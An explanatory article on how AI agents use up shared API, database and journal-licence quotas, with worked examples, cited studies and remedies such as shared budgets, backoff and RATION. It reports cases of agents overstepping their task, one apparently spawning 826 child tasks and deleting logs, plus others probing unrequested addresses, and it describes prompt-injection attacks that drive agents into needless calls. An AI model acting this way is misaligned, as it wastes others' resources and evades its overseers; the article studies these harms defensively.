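# How AI agents use up shared API and database quotas, and how quotas can be designed to prevent it

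## What is a shared quota, and when does an AI agent monopolise it?

A shared quota is an allowance of a service, such as database searches or publisher downloads, that several people or programs share. An AI agent monopolises the quota when it uses so much that other users cannot get the minimum they need for their work, whether or not anyone intended this. Scripts with loops did this long before language models and still can, but agents make it easier because a one-sentence instruction from someone who has never written a script can start thousands of requests, running in parallel and through the night.

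Suppose that before going to bed, a doctoral student asks a research agent to find every paper on nitrogen-fixing soil bacteria and tabulate the growth rates in them. The agent searches the library's databases, finds 5,000 candidate papers, starts twenty copies of itself to get through them faster, and fetches the full texts through the university's subscription. At four in the morning, the journal platform's monitoring software flags the traffic and blocks the university's network, leaving the table half finished. By nine, nobody on campus can open a journal article, including a doctor at the university hospital who wants a dosing study before her ward round.

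### Agents, APIs and principals

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe the loop in three steps. The agent plans how to make progress on the task, acts with its tools, observes the outcome, and repeats. The loop separates an agent from a chatbot that answers once. It also makes an agent's quota use hard to predict, because the number of turns depends on when the model judges the task done.

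Many of an agent's tools connect to external services through an API, an interface that lets one program request data or work from another. Providers usually measure API use by counting requests, each of which might run one search or fetch one record or article.

An agent's principal is the person or organisation that it acts for and that a provider can charge for its use. In the example, this is the student. But the journal platform contracts with the university and admits readers by the university's network addresses, so its staff see the student's agent and the hospital doctor as the same customer. Everyone on campus draws on one shared pool, which is a single quota, licence or block of capacity used by many principals.

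### Four things that can run out

The simplest limit is a rate limit, which caps how fast a caller may send requests. A weather service might accept 10 requests a second from each phone app. If an app sends an eleventh in the same second, the service refuses it, and the app can try again a moment later.

A quota limits total use over a longer period. For example, a family might share 50 gigabytes of mobile data a month. If a teenager streams films for the first three days, the rest of the family may be offline until the month ends. An agent can obey a rate limit and still use up a quota. At a permitted 10 requests a second, it uses up a daily quota of 10,000 requests in under 17 minutes, without a single request being refused.

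Rate limits and quotas also differ in whether capacity left unused at night is still available in the morning. Under a rate limit, requests that nobody sends at 3 a.m. can't be saved for 9 a.m., so an agent can use all the spare capacity overnight without harming anyone. With a quota, whatever the agent uses at 3 a.m. is unavailable to other users in the morning, so running a big job overnight leaves them no more than running it during the day would.

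A concurrency limit caps how many requests, connections or users may be active at once. Software licences with a fixed number of seats work this way, as do database connection pools. Opening a database connection takes time, so a web application usually keeps a fixed set open, say 20, and lends one to each incoming request while its query runs. If an agent sends 20 analytical queries that take three minutes each, it holds the whole pool, and everyone else's requests wait until a connection is free or they time out. The number of queries in progress equals the arrival rate multiplied by the duration, so the agent can keep the pool full with fewer than seven new queries a minute. A rate limit of 10 a second would never take effect. A concurrency limit usually reflects a physical constraint. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, says processor time determines how many simultaneous requests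 an API can handle before it slows down.

Permission under a licence is an unusual case because nothing is used up. Suppose one member of a household gives the password for a shared streaming account to a dozen friends, against the terms. The company suspends the account, and the whole household loses the service even though no quota had run out. What happened on the invented campus was of this kind. This kind of loss is also the slowest to fix. A rate limit recovers in seconds, a quota at its reset date and a connection pool when the queries finish, while a suspended licence comes back when the provider decides to restore it.

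### The formal definition

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, give a definition of what they call "priority monopolization", which they study in a simulation where three agents compete for cheap hours on one graphics processor. Let $R_t$ be the capacity available in period $t$, and let $R$ be the sum of these capacities over a horizon of $T$ periods. Over the same horizon agent $i$ receives a total of $X_i$, and it needs at least $C_i^{\star}$ to finish its task. Monopolisation occurs if, for some small $\epsilon \ge 0$, a coalition $S$ of agents has

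$$\sum_{i \in S} X_i \ge (1 - \epsilon)\, R,$$

while some agent $j$ outside $S$ has

$$X_j < C_j^{\star}.$$

A group monopolises a shared quota when it takes nearly all of the capacity and at least one outsider gets less than its task requires. Both conditions are necessary, so an agent that takes 99% of a pool nobody else wants to use does not monopolise it. The outsider is starved, meaning that the service refuses or delays its requests until its task fails.

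Suppose three users share 100 requests and $\epsilon$ is 0.05, so "nearly all" means 95 or more. User A runs an agent and needs 60 requests, B needs 30 and C needs 10. These needs total 100, so the requests can be divided to meet everyone's needs.

| Requests to A, B, C | Largest relevant share | Who falls short | Monopolisation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 30, 10 | A and B together: 90 | nobody | no |
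| 96, 4, 0 | A alone: 96 | B and C | yes |
| 70, 22, 8 | A and B together: 92 | B and C | no |
| 62, 36, 2 | A and B together: 98 | C | yes |

People who worry about runaway agents usually have a division like 96, 4, 0 in mind. The other two unequal divisions show where the definition is loose. With 70, 22 and 8, A holds ten requests it does not need while both B and C fail, but no coalition reaches 95. If $\epsilon$ were raised to 0.3, A's 70 would be enough. The result therefore depends heavily on what counts as "small", and Huang and colleagues do not fix a value. With 62, 36 and 2, A and B count as a coalition even though they may have no connection to each other, because the formula does not require any agreement between them.

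The definition doesn't require intent either. Huang and colleagues write of agents that "strategically capture" a scarce resource, and they class the risk under incentive exploitation, but their mathematical conditions are more general. An agent that fetches papers with no representation of the other readers satisfies the two conditions just as well as one that schemes. This generality makes the definition useful for shared quotas.

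Whether an agent monopolises a quota also depends on the horizon $T$ over which its share is measured. Suppose the pool allows 100 requests a day, and the agent takes 96 of them on Monday and then stops. Its share is 96% for Monday but only about 14% for the week (96 of 700), and its use would not stand out in a monthly report. A user with a deadline on Monday evening still missed it. A sensible $T$ is therefore the time within which the other users need their answer, which may be much shorter than the provider's billing period.

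The definition fits the suspended licence badly. The student's agent took far fewer articles than the platform could have served to the campus, but it caused the provider to cut $R_t$ to zero for everyone, including the agent. The outsiders starve, as the definition requires, but nobody holds the capacity they lost. Counting each user's share would not have predicted the block, so limits on shares alone cannot prevent one.

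### Attacks, bills and ordinary congestion

A denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a service to make it unavailable, can look identical in the provider's logs to an agent monopolising a quota, but the attack is intentional. *Agentic Resource Consumption*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques maintained by the American research non-profit MITRE, describes how an adversary can mount such an attack through someone else's agent. The adversary plants instructions in the text or tool data that the agent reads, and the agent then makes needless API queries or fans one request out into many. One sample instruction is to summarise the same text 1,000 times. The agent's principal is innocent in this case, since the intent is the adversary's.

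An agent can use up a shared quota because of an attack or by accident. Pillar Security's *Runaway Agent / Reasoning Loop DoS*, from a company that sells protection for AI systems, gives an example of each. In one, hostile input drives an agent into a loop of 10,000 retries. In the other, a misconfigured chain of agents keeps spawning sub-agents until the model's API quota is gone. These are illustrations, not reported incidents, but they show that a user who is locked out cannot tell which has happened. The difference matters a lot to whoever has to fix the problem, because an attacker will look for a way round any limit, while the doctoral student would probably have accepted one if anybody had offered it.

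A large bill is a different harm, because it falls on whoever pays. Palo Alto Networks gives the example of a forgotten API key that keeps calling a facial-recognition service and can run up a six-figure bill before anyone notices. If the service has spare capacity, its other customers are unaffected. The two harms overlap when users share a capped budget. If a laboratory puts a hard cap of $500 a month on a key that ten people use, the cap protects it from a surprise invoice but also turns the budget into a shared quota measured in dollars. One person's agent can use up that quota by the fourth of the month, and the cap then locks out the other nine people.

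Finally, congestion has no dominant user. On the first day of term, 3,000 students may open the same reading list within ten minutes, and the site becomes very slow even though each student wants only a page or two. Limiting any one student would not help, so the service needs more capacity or a queue.

Read literally, the formula of Huang and colleagues does not separate congestion from monopolisation when there are many users. Suppose 100 users share a pool of 100 requests, and each needs two but takes one. Any 99 of them form a "coalition" $S$ with 99% of the capacity, and the remaining user is one request short, so both conditions hold. This hardly matters in a simulation with three agents, but on a campus with 20,000 readers, every busy morning would count as monopolisation. Requiring $S$ to be small, either one principal or a few agents, solves this problem, and "monopolisation" has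 that narrower sense below.

### How OWASP classifies the risk

Security teams often take their vocabulary from OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of risks for software developers. None of its current categories for language-model or agentic applications has "shared quota" in its name. The nearest is "Unbounded Consumption", from the language-model list. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* applies the term to an application that allows "excessive and uncontrolled inferences" (an inference is one run of the model), and lists denial of service, financial loss, degraded service and model theft as consequences.

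OWASP (2026) published the current edition, *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, in August. The entry keeps its name, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it rose from tenth place to sixth. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a comparison of the two editions by the penetration-testing firm Citadelo, reports that no other category climbed as far. Community votes still decide most of the ranking and incident data counts for a quarter, so the climb reflects professional worry at least as much as the number of cases. Invicti, another security vendor, describes a shift in the entry's emphasis from denial of service to cost asymmetry, where an attacker spends almost nothing to trigger very expensive computation.

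OWASP's separate list for agents, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), has ten categories, coded ASI01 to ASI10. None of their names refers to resource exhaustion, but "Tool Misuse and Exploitation" and "Cascading Failures" come close. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains the first as agents misusing legitimate tools because of ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges or poisoned inputs. An instruction to find "every paper" could well count as an ambiguous prompt. Pillar Security lists the runaway loops it describes under both Cascading Failures and Unbounded Consumption, though that mapping is the company's own.

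The best match is in OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a longer catalogue of threats that accompanies the agentic list. Its "Resource Overload" threat includes a scenario called "API Quota Depletion", in which an attacker bombards an agent with requests that trigger excessive calls to an outside API. This uses up the system's quota, blocks legitimate use and costs a lot of money. Without the attacker, this is the ordinary case of an agent using up a quota by accident. OWASP comes close to describing that case when it explains that agents are prone to overload because they schedule their own tasks, start further processes and coordinate with other agents without direct human oversight.

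The wording still leaves two gaps. OWASP defines Resource Overload as a deliberate attack, so an organisation that checks its systems only against that definition could miss the well-meaning research agent. Unbounded Consumption is mainly about the resources of the application that runs the model, but in the campus example that application was fine and the agent harmed readers of someone else's service. OWASP covers the provider's side of the problem in its older list for APIs, under "Unrestricted Resource Consumption".

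The second gap affects which controls a team will think to install. For Unbounded Consumption, Citadelo recommends cost controls that count tokens (the fragments of text by which model providers charge), hard spending caps, and circuit breakers that stop an agent when it loops or fans out too much. Token counts and spending caps protect the operator's budget. But a short program that downloads 5,000 articles takes an agent very few tokens to write and none to run, so the only one of these controls that would have stopped the student's agent is a circuit breaker that also counts the program's downloads.

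## How does an agent use up a shared quota, and how can its operator prevent that?

An agent can use up a shared quota by splitting one job into many requests, repeating failed requests, looking up the same things again, or never ending the job. The damage is harder to contain if the agent works under somebody else's credentials. The agent's operator, the person or company that runs it, can build a remedy for each of these faults into the agent's software, and most of the remedies are older than language models.

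### Fan-out and the shared budget

Engineers call it fan-out when one instruction leads to many requests, often through sub-agents, which are copies of the agent that each do part of the job. Suppose the company behind the doctoral student's research tool limits every agent to 1,000 requests. If her agent starts twenty copies, they can send 20,000 requests between them. If each copy starts twenty of its own, those 400 new copies can send 400,000 requests without any of them exceeding its limit.

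The limit therefore has to apply to the whole job, with all the sub-agents drawing on one budget. The simplest version is a shared counter that starts at 1,000, which every sub-agent must reduce by one before sending a request. The check and the deduction must happen in a single step, or two sub-agents can both read "1 left" and both send. Alternatively, the parent agent can divide its budget among its sub-agents, say 50 requests for each of twenty, and any sub-agent that starts others must take their budgets out of its own 50. The total then can't pass 1,000 however many levels of sub-agents there are, though one may run short while another finishes with 30 requests unused. In either design, the software that all the agent's traffic passes through should keep the count, so that it includes requests from any script the agent runs.

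Cross (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs*, reports a case with no such budget, in which a single prompt on 10 July 2026 led an agent running on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to start 826 child tasks. These reportedly used an estimated $78,000 of tokens before anyone noticed. The prompt asked for a check of a user interface, but the agent went on to work on backend infrastructure and releases. The details deserve caution because the outlet, Auton AI News, is minor and the cost is an estimate. Still, the figures show why child tasks need a shared budget. They cost about $94 each on average, so a $100 cap on each might have barely reduced the bill, while a $1,000 cap on the whole job would have stopped it at little more than 1% of the cost.

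A shared budget doesn't determine how much each agent gets. Reid and colleagues describe an organisation that gives a team of agents a fixed pool of API credits that resets daily. Each agent calls the API whenever doing so helps with its own task, and none has an incentive to conserve. The pool runs out well before the reset, and every agent's task stalls, even if that agent used few credits.

This example from Reid and colleagues is hypothetical, and they give no figures for it. Suppose the pool holds 10,000 credits, nine agents use 200 an hour each, and a tenth uses 20. If they start at 9 a.m., the pool is empty by about 2:30 p.m., and the tenth agent is blocked along with the others even though it has used only about 110 credits, roughly 1% of the pool. Reid and colleagues add that an agent may entirely overlook the aim of making a resource last unless someone specifies it. Even with that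 aim in its instructions, it may balance the task against preserving the pool differently than its principal intended.

Sub-agents on one job can reasonably share a usage counter, since they all work toward the same result. Agents that work for different people each need a guaranteed share of the quota, which depends on how capacity is divided, not on how any one agent behaves.

### Retries

Network requests sometimes fail for reasons that pass in a second, so most software retries them. When several layers of software each retry independently, the number of requests multiplies. Suppose the code that sends an agent's web requests makes up to four attempts before it reports a failure, as do the journal-search tool built on that code and the framework that runs the agent's tools. If the journal platform is down, the framework runs the tool four times, each run calls the sending code four times,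 and each call sends four requests, so one failing search produces 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests.

The model sits above all three layers. If it reads the error and searches again with slightly different wording, the new search leads to another 64 requests. Twenty sub-agents that each encounter one failure send 1,280 requests in total.

A developer can easily miss this in testing, because the multiplication hardly appears while the service works. Every layer stops at the first success, so the three together behave like a single loop of up to 64 attempts. If each attempt fails independently with probability $p$, where $p$ is less than 1, the average number of requests per search is

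$$E = \frac{1 - p^{64}}{1 - p}.$$

The average is 1.1 requests when one attempt in ten fails, 2 when half fail, about 10 when nine in ten fail, and the full 64 when every attempt fails. Retries therefore add the most load when the service is least able to handle it, and they can keep an overloaded service from recovering. An exhausted quota is the worst case, since every request fails until the reset. Some providers also count refused requests against the quota, so retries can use up an allowance that other people need.

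The first remedy is to let only one layer retry and have the others pass the error upwards, which cuts 64 requests to four. The second is to wait between attempts. With exponential backoff, the software picks a random delay up to a limit that doubles after each failure, for example from one second to two, four and eight. Without the randomness, twenty sub-agents refused at the same moment would all retry together, and the service might well refuse them again. If their retries are spread randomly over eight seconds, they arrive at an average of 2.5 a second.

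Often the service also states how long to wait. A web service that refuses a caller for exceeding a limit normally replies with status code 429, "Too Many Requests". The reply may include a Retry-After field, which gives a number of seconds or a date and time. An agent's software should wait at least that long, even if its own schedule would allow an earlier retry. It should also apply the wait to every sub-agent that uses the same key, since otherwise each of the others will send a request and be refused before it waits.

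If the wait is hours long, the agent should save the work it has finished and tell its principal. The operator should write these rules into the code that sends the requests. If the rules are only in the prompt, the model decides on each turn whether "Too Many Requests" means stop or try another route.

### Repeated look-ups and the load on databases

The twenty sub-agents reading about soil bacteria will keep finding the same review articles in the references, and each may fetch them again. A shared cache prevents this by storing each answer and returning it when any sub-agent repeats the request, so twenty fetches of one record become one. If all twenty request the record before the first answer arrives, the cache needs to send one request and have the other nineteen wait for its result. Each stored answer also needs an expiry time, since a bibliographic record may stay correct for years,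 while the number of free seats on a flight may be wrong within seconds.

*Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) measures how much agents repeat themselves when they query databases. The paper uses the term "agentic speculation" for how an agent explores an unfamiliar database. The agent sends many trial queries to find out which tables exist and what they hold, and mixes these with partial attempts at the answer.

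Their first study used a benchmark called BIRD, in which a model must turn an English question into a query in SQL, the standard database language. It tested two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, in two setups. In one, several agents attempted the same question independently and another agent picked among their solutions. In the other, a single agent kept sending queries until it settled on an answer. Success rates rose by between 14% and 70% as the number of requests increased, so an operator who cares about accuracy has a reason to let agents send more requests.

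Much of the extra work was duplicated. Liu and colleagues took 50 independent attempts by GPT-4o-mini at each question and split the resulting query plans into sub-plans, which are smaller operations such as scanning or joining tables. The distinct sub-plans often made up less than 10–20% of the total. A cache that stores complete answers would miss this overlap, because two queries can share most of their sub-plans and still differ as wholes. To avoid repeating the shared sub-plans, the database itself would have to share work between queries.

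In the second study, OpenAI's o3 model had to combine information from two separate databases. It attempted each of 22 tasks twice, and about half of the 44 attempts gave a correct answer. Each attempt used an average of 12.67 SQL queries.

| Activity | Queries per attempt, no hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring tables | 3.44 | 2.95 |
| Exploring particular columns | 3.56 | 2.57 |
| Attempting part of the query | 4.28 | 2.71 |
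| Attempting the whole query | 1.26 | 1.05 |
| All SQL queries | 12.67 | 10.38 |

The agents used more than half of their queries to find out what the databases contained. The researchers cut the total number of queries by 18% by adding short background hints to the prompt, such as which column held the relevant information. An operator can similarly give the agent a description of the database at the start.

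The evidence here is stronger for wasteful repetition than for overwhelming volume. Liu and colleagues write that one agent can "theoretically" issue hundreds or thousands of requests a second, but a human analyst might send a dozen queries, the number cited per task, in a morning. The researchers, not an agent, chose to run 50 attempts in parallel. The load on a database would become noticeable only if operators ran agents in such numbers, which they might do because it improves accuracy.

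A year later, Patel, Jha and colleagues (2026) challenged the prediction that this kind of querying will become the bottleneck for databases, in *What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?* Ion Stoica and Matei Zaharia co-wrote both this paper and the earlier one. The team ran three generations of OpenAI models in the same general coding agent on a benchmark of multi-step business analyses. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in mid-2026, needed about a quarter as many turns per task as o3, from early 2025, and its accuracy was more than 35 percentage points higher. Most of the reduction in turns came from fewer analytical queries and less checking and recovery.

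This is good evidence that o3's habits of 2025 are a poor guide to current agents. It is weaker evidence about the total load on a shared database, because Patel and colleagues counted turns per task, and a single turn can run a script that sends many queries. The load also depends on how many tasks people give the agents. If an office asks its agents four times as many questions because they have become better at answering them, the extra questions cancel out the reduction in turns per task.

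GPT-5.6 Sol still spent a substantial part of its work exploring the database's structure, since a model can't learn from training how a particular company has arranged its tables. Patel and colleagues therefore had the model write notes about the databases in advance, using 12 sample queries, and gave it the notes with each new task. Notes on the structure markedly reduced exploration. They took 57 minutes and $9.60 to produce, and accuracy fell modestly, possibly because the agent relied on them too heavily. Notes written to improve accuracy raised it by 19 points but made the agent slower. Both kinds of notes go out of date when the tables change, so an operator who stores them has to maintain them.

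### Loops and ceilings

An agent keeps going if its model never marks the task as done. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, retells a case that he credits to a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. A global financial-services provider was using an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounts. When the agent met a corrupted empty value, the tool that should have formatted the record failed, and the agent repeatedly tried to correct it. In under an hour, it made more than 15,000 calls, which cost about $50,000 and disrupted live business transactions that were not part of its task. Churchill's account is second-hand and does not name the provider.

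An operator can keep an agent from using up a shared quota by limiting its steps, calls and spending. A limit of 50 steps, or turns of the agent's loop, stops an agent that makes the same call on every turn. But one step can run a script that makes many calls, so calls need their own limit. A spending limit is for when a few calls are very expensive. When the agent reaches any of these limits, it should save its results and report what is left to do. If it stops without doing this, whoever assigned the job will probably start it again and use the quota twice for the same work.

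*The $1.6 Million Weekend*, a March 2026 article in the software developer magazine SD Times, gives an extreme example of a runaway loop. In the story, a company's service reviews contracts at $1.58 a document. On a Friday evening, an agent hits a timeout and starts retrying, and by Monday morning it has processed the same document 1,000 times. Across a batch of 1,000 contracts, the bill is $1.58 × 1,000 × 1,000, or roughly $1.6 million.

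The article's sum is right, and the mechanism it describes is possible. A timeout means only that no answer came in time. The service may still finish the work and charge for it, in which case each retry pays for the same review again. If the service supports it, the agent can attach the same identifier to every attempt, so that the service recognises the repeat and returns the first result. A million calls over a weekend of about 60 hours is fewer than five a second, which fits the article's statement that every request respected the rate limits.

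But there is little evidence that it happened. The article names no firm and cites no document or witness, and its total is right only if all 1,000 contracts failed in the same way. Apidays' *Manjunath Bhat*, a newsletter issue that summarises the piece, identifies the article's author as Derric Gilling and calls the case "an example". Gilling argues that businesses need gateways that track an agent's spending over a whole session. He co-founded Moesif, which sells API analytics, so he has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though this doesn't make his argument wrong.

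A second version adds to the doubt. Fuze's *The $1.6M Weekend* (2026), a blog post published the same month by a company that sells a safety tool for agents, presents the story as a lesson learned "the hard way". The total is the same, but it comes from 4,847 calls at $330 each, over 200 times the price per call in the SD Times version, and the trigger is a malformed response instead of a timeout. Fuze also claims that the agent avoided a limit of 50 iterations by varying its queries, but such a limit normally counts turns whatever the queries contain, so varying them wouldn't avoid it. The $1.6 million is best treated as a worked example that others have retold as a real event.

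Even if it were true, it would be waste, not starvation. The enterprise pays for reviews it doesn't need, but no other user has to go without in either version.

Better-documented cases of overspending are easy to find. In *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project*, Jacobs relays Financial Times reporting on an Amazon project that used a Claude model to match author information with product listings. The project went 860% over budget, and nobody noticed for five months. The budget must have been a little under $190,000, so a spending cap at twice that amount would have saved about $1.4 million. The project may not have involved an agent at all, and again the loss was Amazon's own.

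A limit also has to stop the agent, not just display its running total on a dashboard. Mint's *This CEO's AI agent burned $1,000 while he was having dinner* reports that Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio, had set his account to buy another $1,000 of credit whenever the balance ran low. Many of his staff needed approval to exceed their limits, but he had no limit, and a weekend of coding with an agent cost him $1,000.

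Ceilings of this kind still seem uncommon, judging by Cognizant's *The fastest way to scale AI agents* (2026). In its survey of people who manage technology spending at large companies in the United States, Britain and India, only 32% had breakers that stop an agent stuck in a loop or a string of retries, the least used safeguard in the survey. Yet 97% said that an agent session had exceeded its expected cost or activity. Cognizant is a consultancy that sells help with such problems, and a session can exceed expectations without doing much harm, so the 36% who reported a material effect on budgets or operations is the more useful figure.

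### Borrowed credentials

Many agents use whatever login or key is available. If a student's agent uses her library account, the library's logs don't distinguish its requests from hers. If it uses the key for her laboratory's website, the agent's searches and the website's searches count against the same limit, and if the provider blocks the key, the website goes down too.

The agent should therefore have its own key. The laboratory can then see what the agent used, give it a lower limit than the website, and revoke its key without affecting anyone else. When a user starts large numbers of agents, SD Times says the credential should identify both the user and the particular agent, so that an audit can show which of 1,000 agents deleted the records.

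If the provider counts use by account, a separate key on the same account doesn't bring a separate quota. It only lets someone see who used up the shared one. Even that isn't possible on the invented campus, because the journal platform doesn't issue keys to the student or her agent.

### RATION: from a user's words to an enforced ceiling

Limits only help if somebody sets them, and most people who use agents will never edit a configuration file. They may well write "send at most three emails" in the request, but by default the model receives this only as text and may lose track of it on a long task. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, October 2026), by researchers at the AI company Perplexity and at Purdue and Rutgers universities, describes software that turns such phrases into limits the agent can't exceed.

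Before the task begins, a language model extracts the explicit constraints from the request. A constraint can fix a value (send only to this address), limit a single action (at most $200 per transfer) or limit a total (at most three emails). An ordinary program without a language model then keeps the running totals and checks every tool call before it takes effect. If a call would break a constraint, the program blocks the call and reports the constraint to the agent.

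RATION also applies limits that the user never mentioned. It groups past tasks by type and records how many tool calls and tokens they used, counting separately the calls that change data or contact a third party. By default, each threshold is the level that 95% of earlier runs stayed within. These thresholds are much softer. An agent that reaches one has to reconsider its next action, and the threshold then rises to 1.5 times its previous value. An agent that started with a threshold of 40 calls could reach 5,000 if it decided to carry on after each of twelve interruptions.

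Du and colleagues built RATION to defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants hostile instructions in what an agent reads, and most of their tests measure how well it does so. On DTap, the hardest of four benchmarks, RATION cut the share of successful attacks from 38.7% to 16.5%. On the other three, the share fell to 1.4% or less. Agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with RATION as without it (80.4% against 80.7% on DTap).

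In tests on the AgentDyn benchmark that added one control at a time, 53.7% of attacks succeeded against the undefended agent. Explicit limits on single actions reduced this to 22.4%, and adding explicit limits on totals reduced it to 9.1%. Limits on totals catch behaviour in which each step is allowed but the steps together do harm. Du and colleagues give the example of an injected log entry that makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. The agent is allowed to restart the service, but nobody can use the service if it keeps restarting.

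In a smaller test that is more relevant to quotas, a service refused agents' requests with 429 errors, with no attacker involved. Without a defence, 11.1% of runs ended in unsafe behaviour, such as probing addresses that the user had not asked for. With RATION, none did, and the agents still completed every task in the runs without errors. When the error was a missing page instead, RATION reduced the unsafe share from 83.3% to zero. The percentages in the 429 test are in steps of about 5.6 points, which suggests only 18 runs, so 11.1% would be two runs. These results are encouraging, but Du and colleagues have not tested whether RATION leaves more of a shared quota for other users.

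RATION would probably have helped only partly. The student asked for every paper and stated no limit, so RATION would have had only its soft thresholds and no ceiling on downloads to enforce. It also counts tool calls within a single task, so a script that fetches 5,000 articles could count as one call, and ten students with a ceiling of 500 downloads each can still take 5,000 between them.

### What the operator's remedies cannot do

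Even a carefully run agent can exhaust a shared pool, because its operator can't see what the other users need. The student's job involves about 5,000 papers. Even with a shared budget, a cache, spaced-out retries and its own key, her agent would have to fetch each paper once, and a request limit low enough to protect the hospital doctor would leave the table unfinished. The agent's software can detect that the pool is empty only when the service refuses a request, and by then the service is refusing everyone else's requests too.

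The remedies also depend on every operator adopting them, and operators have more incentive to adopt some than others. A spending ceiling protects the operator's own money, so most operators will want one after their first unexpectedly large bill. Making fewer requests on a flat-rate subscription saves the operator no money, and it may reduce accuracy if the gains that Liu and colleagues found from extra requests carry over to other work.

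Suppose ten laboratories share 10,000 database searches a day. Nine of them cap their agents at 500 each, and the tenth sets no cap and takes the remaining 5,500. If the nine then halve their caps to be considerate, the tenth can take 7,750. Reid and colleagues expect the same when organisations share a resource. They write that an organisation that configures its agents to respect the resource "is quickly out-extracted by counterparties that do not". They conclude that limits have to come from the rules and infrastructure that all users share, which no single operator can opt out of.

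## What happens when automated downloading uses up a university's journal access?

Automated downloading can cause a university to lose access to a publisher's journals within minutes, and library staff may need weeks to restore it. The publisher blocks the network address the downloads came from, which thousands of readers may share. Scripts and reference managers were causing such blocks long before language-model agents existed. A stack of falling books caused one at Kyoto University. There seems to be no public report yet of an AI agent causing a block, though agents have begun to search journals through university logins.

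### How campus access works

A university library typically buys one licence from each publisher for all its students and staff, and the publisher recognises them by their network address. Readers at home therefore log in to a proxy, a university server that forwards their requests from a campus address. The proxy records who each reader is, but the publisher may see only the address. The Kyoto University Library Network warns in *Electronic Journal "Excessive Access" Recent Case* (2018) that its users all reach a journal website under one common address, so a publisher may mistake several of them for one person making excessive use of the site.

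Licences also restrict how people download. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) library says in *Responsible Use of Online Resources* that almost all its licences prohibit "systematic" or "excessive" downloading. Its examples include downloading items in rapid succession, downloading whole journal issues, and using any automated program.

Many licences set no numerical limit on downloads. The University of Sydney Library says in *Blocked or suspended users* that publishers often define the limits only as "reasonable" or "fair" use. The library at KAUST, a research university in Saudi Arabia, says in *Appropriate use of Library e-resources* that publishers don't publish their thresholds. But the University of British Columbia's licence for Factiva, an archive of news and business publications, covers 100 articles a session, according to the university library's *Factiva*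 (2025). The library explains that vendors usually allow for what a person can reasonably read. An agent built to read 5,000 papers overnight exceeds that standard, even if a student needs every one of them.

### Three ways to lose access

A campus can lose access because its readers use up a fixed allowance, because other users occupy every seat, or because the publisher suspends the university. To see how these differ, suppose that at 11 p.m. the doctoral student's research agent starts twelve sub-agents, and each fetches one article every 10 seconds. Together they fetch 72 articles a minute, or 4,320 an hour.

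If the licence allows the campus 20,000 articles a month, the allowance lasts about 4.6 hours and runs out shortly before 3:40 a.m. The student's 5,000 papers would take only 70 minutes and use a quarter of the allowance. The agent would use up the rest only if it also fetched the papers' references, though three other students running similar jobs would have the same effect. After that, the platform blocks downloads for everyone, including the agent, until the next month begins or the library buys more.

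Some licences limit how many people can use a database at once. Harvard paid for Factiva this way in 2007, when The Harvard Crimson reported that the business school had bought its students six more seats. If the invented licence has ten seats and each of the twelve sub-agents opens its own session, ten of them fill the seats within seconds, and the other two have to wait, as does the hospital doctor. Slower downloading would not help her, because a session takes up a seat whether it fetches one article an hour or 360. She gets in when a sub-agent logs out or the platform ends an idle session. If the agent's software logs in once and all twelve sub-agents share that session, they might take up only one seat.

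The publisher would probably suspend access long before the allowance ran out. Kyoto lists two levels of use that publishers have judged excessive: more than 25 accesses in five minutes, and about 450 in two and a half hours. The twelve sub-agents would reach 25 accesses in 21 seconds, with more than 99% of the monthly allowance unused. Even one sub-agent would be too fast, at 30 articles in five minutes. Buying a bigger allowance therefore doesn't protect a library from this kind of suspension.

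### From the block to restored access

Who loses access depends on which IP addresses the publisher blocks. If the whole campus shares one address, blocking it cuts off everyone. A template letter by Rathmel, of the University of Kansas Libraries, covers a case in which the publisher blocks only the addresses that serve remote users. People at home then lose access to the journals, while readers in the library may not notice any change.

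Geuther's *Into the Breach* describes the procedure at Kansas State University. The publisher sends the electronic resources librarian the blocked address and a description of the suspicious activity. The librarian asks the library's IT staff to investigate and informs two senior colleagues. The IT staff pass the details to the university's security team, who continue the investigation and contact the suspected user. Once the activity stops, the librarian closes the case with the publisher.

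In the invented case, the publisher blocks access less than 30 seconds after 11 p.m., and the librarian probably doesn't read its email until arriving in the morning. No one starts looking for the cause until ten hours after the block. The security team then compares the publisher's time stamps with the proxy's log and finds the student's account.

HKUST Library reports that publishers require it to inform the person responsible and obtain an assurance that the downloading will not happen again. Restoring access usually takes a lot of time and negotiation, and the library gives the offender 10 demerit points. The student can promise to stop using the agent. If she keeps using it, she will find it harder to promise that it won't download in bulk, because she never told it to do so. A student in one of Kyoto's cases was in a similar position. He knew the rule against systematic downloading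 and believed he wasn't using the automatic download function in his reference software, but it was running anyway.

### Lockouts on record

At Harvard in 2007, one user downloaded more than five million articles from Factiva. The user averaged 55,000 a day, while the whole university normally downloaded about 1,000. Library staff and Factiva suspected a script because the rate reached four articles a second. Lydia Petersen, who managed content at the business school's library, thought the user might be doing text mining, the computer analysis of large collections of text, and didn't suspect deliberate wrongdoing.

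Factiva alerted Petersen in late July, but library staff thought the figures might be a fluke and waited for more statistics. By the time they blocked the address, the downloads had been running for about three months. The Harvard Crimson mentions no other reader who lost access in that time. However, all readers could have lost it, because Factiva could end the contract at will even though the licence set no explicit limit on articles. Petersen said there was no particularly good alternative.

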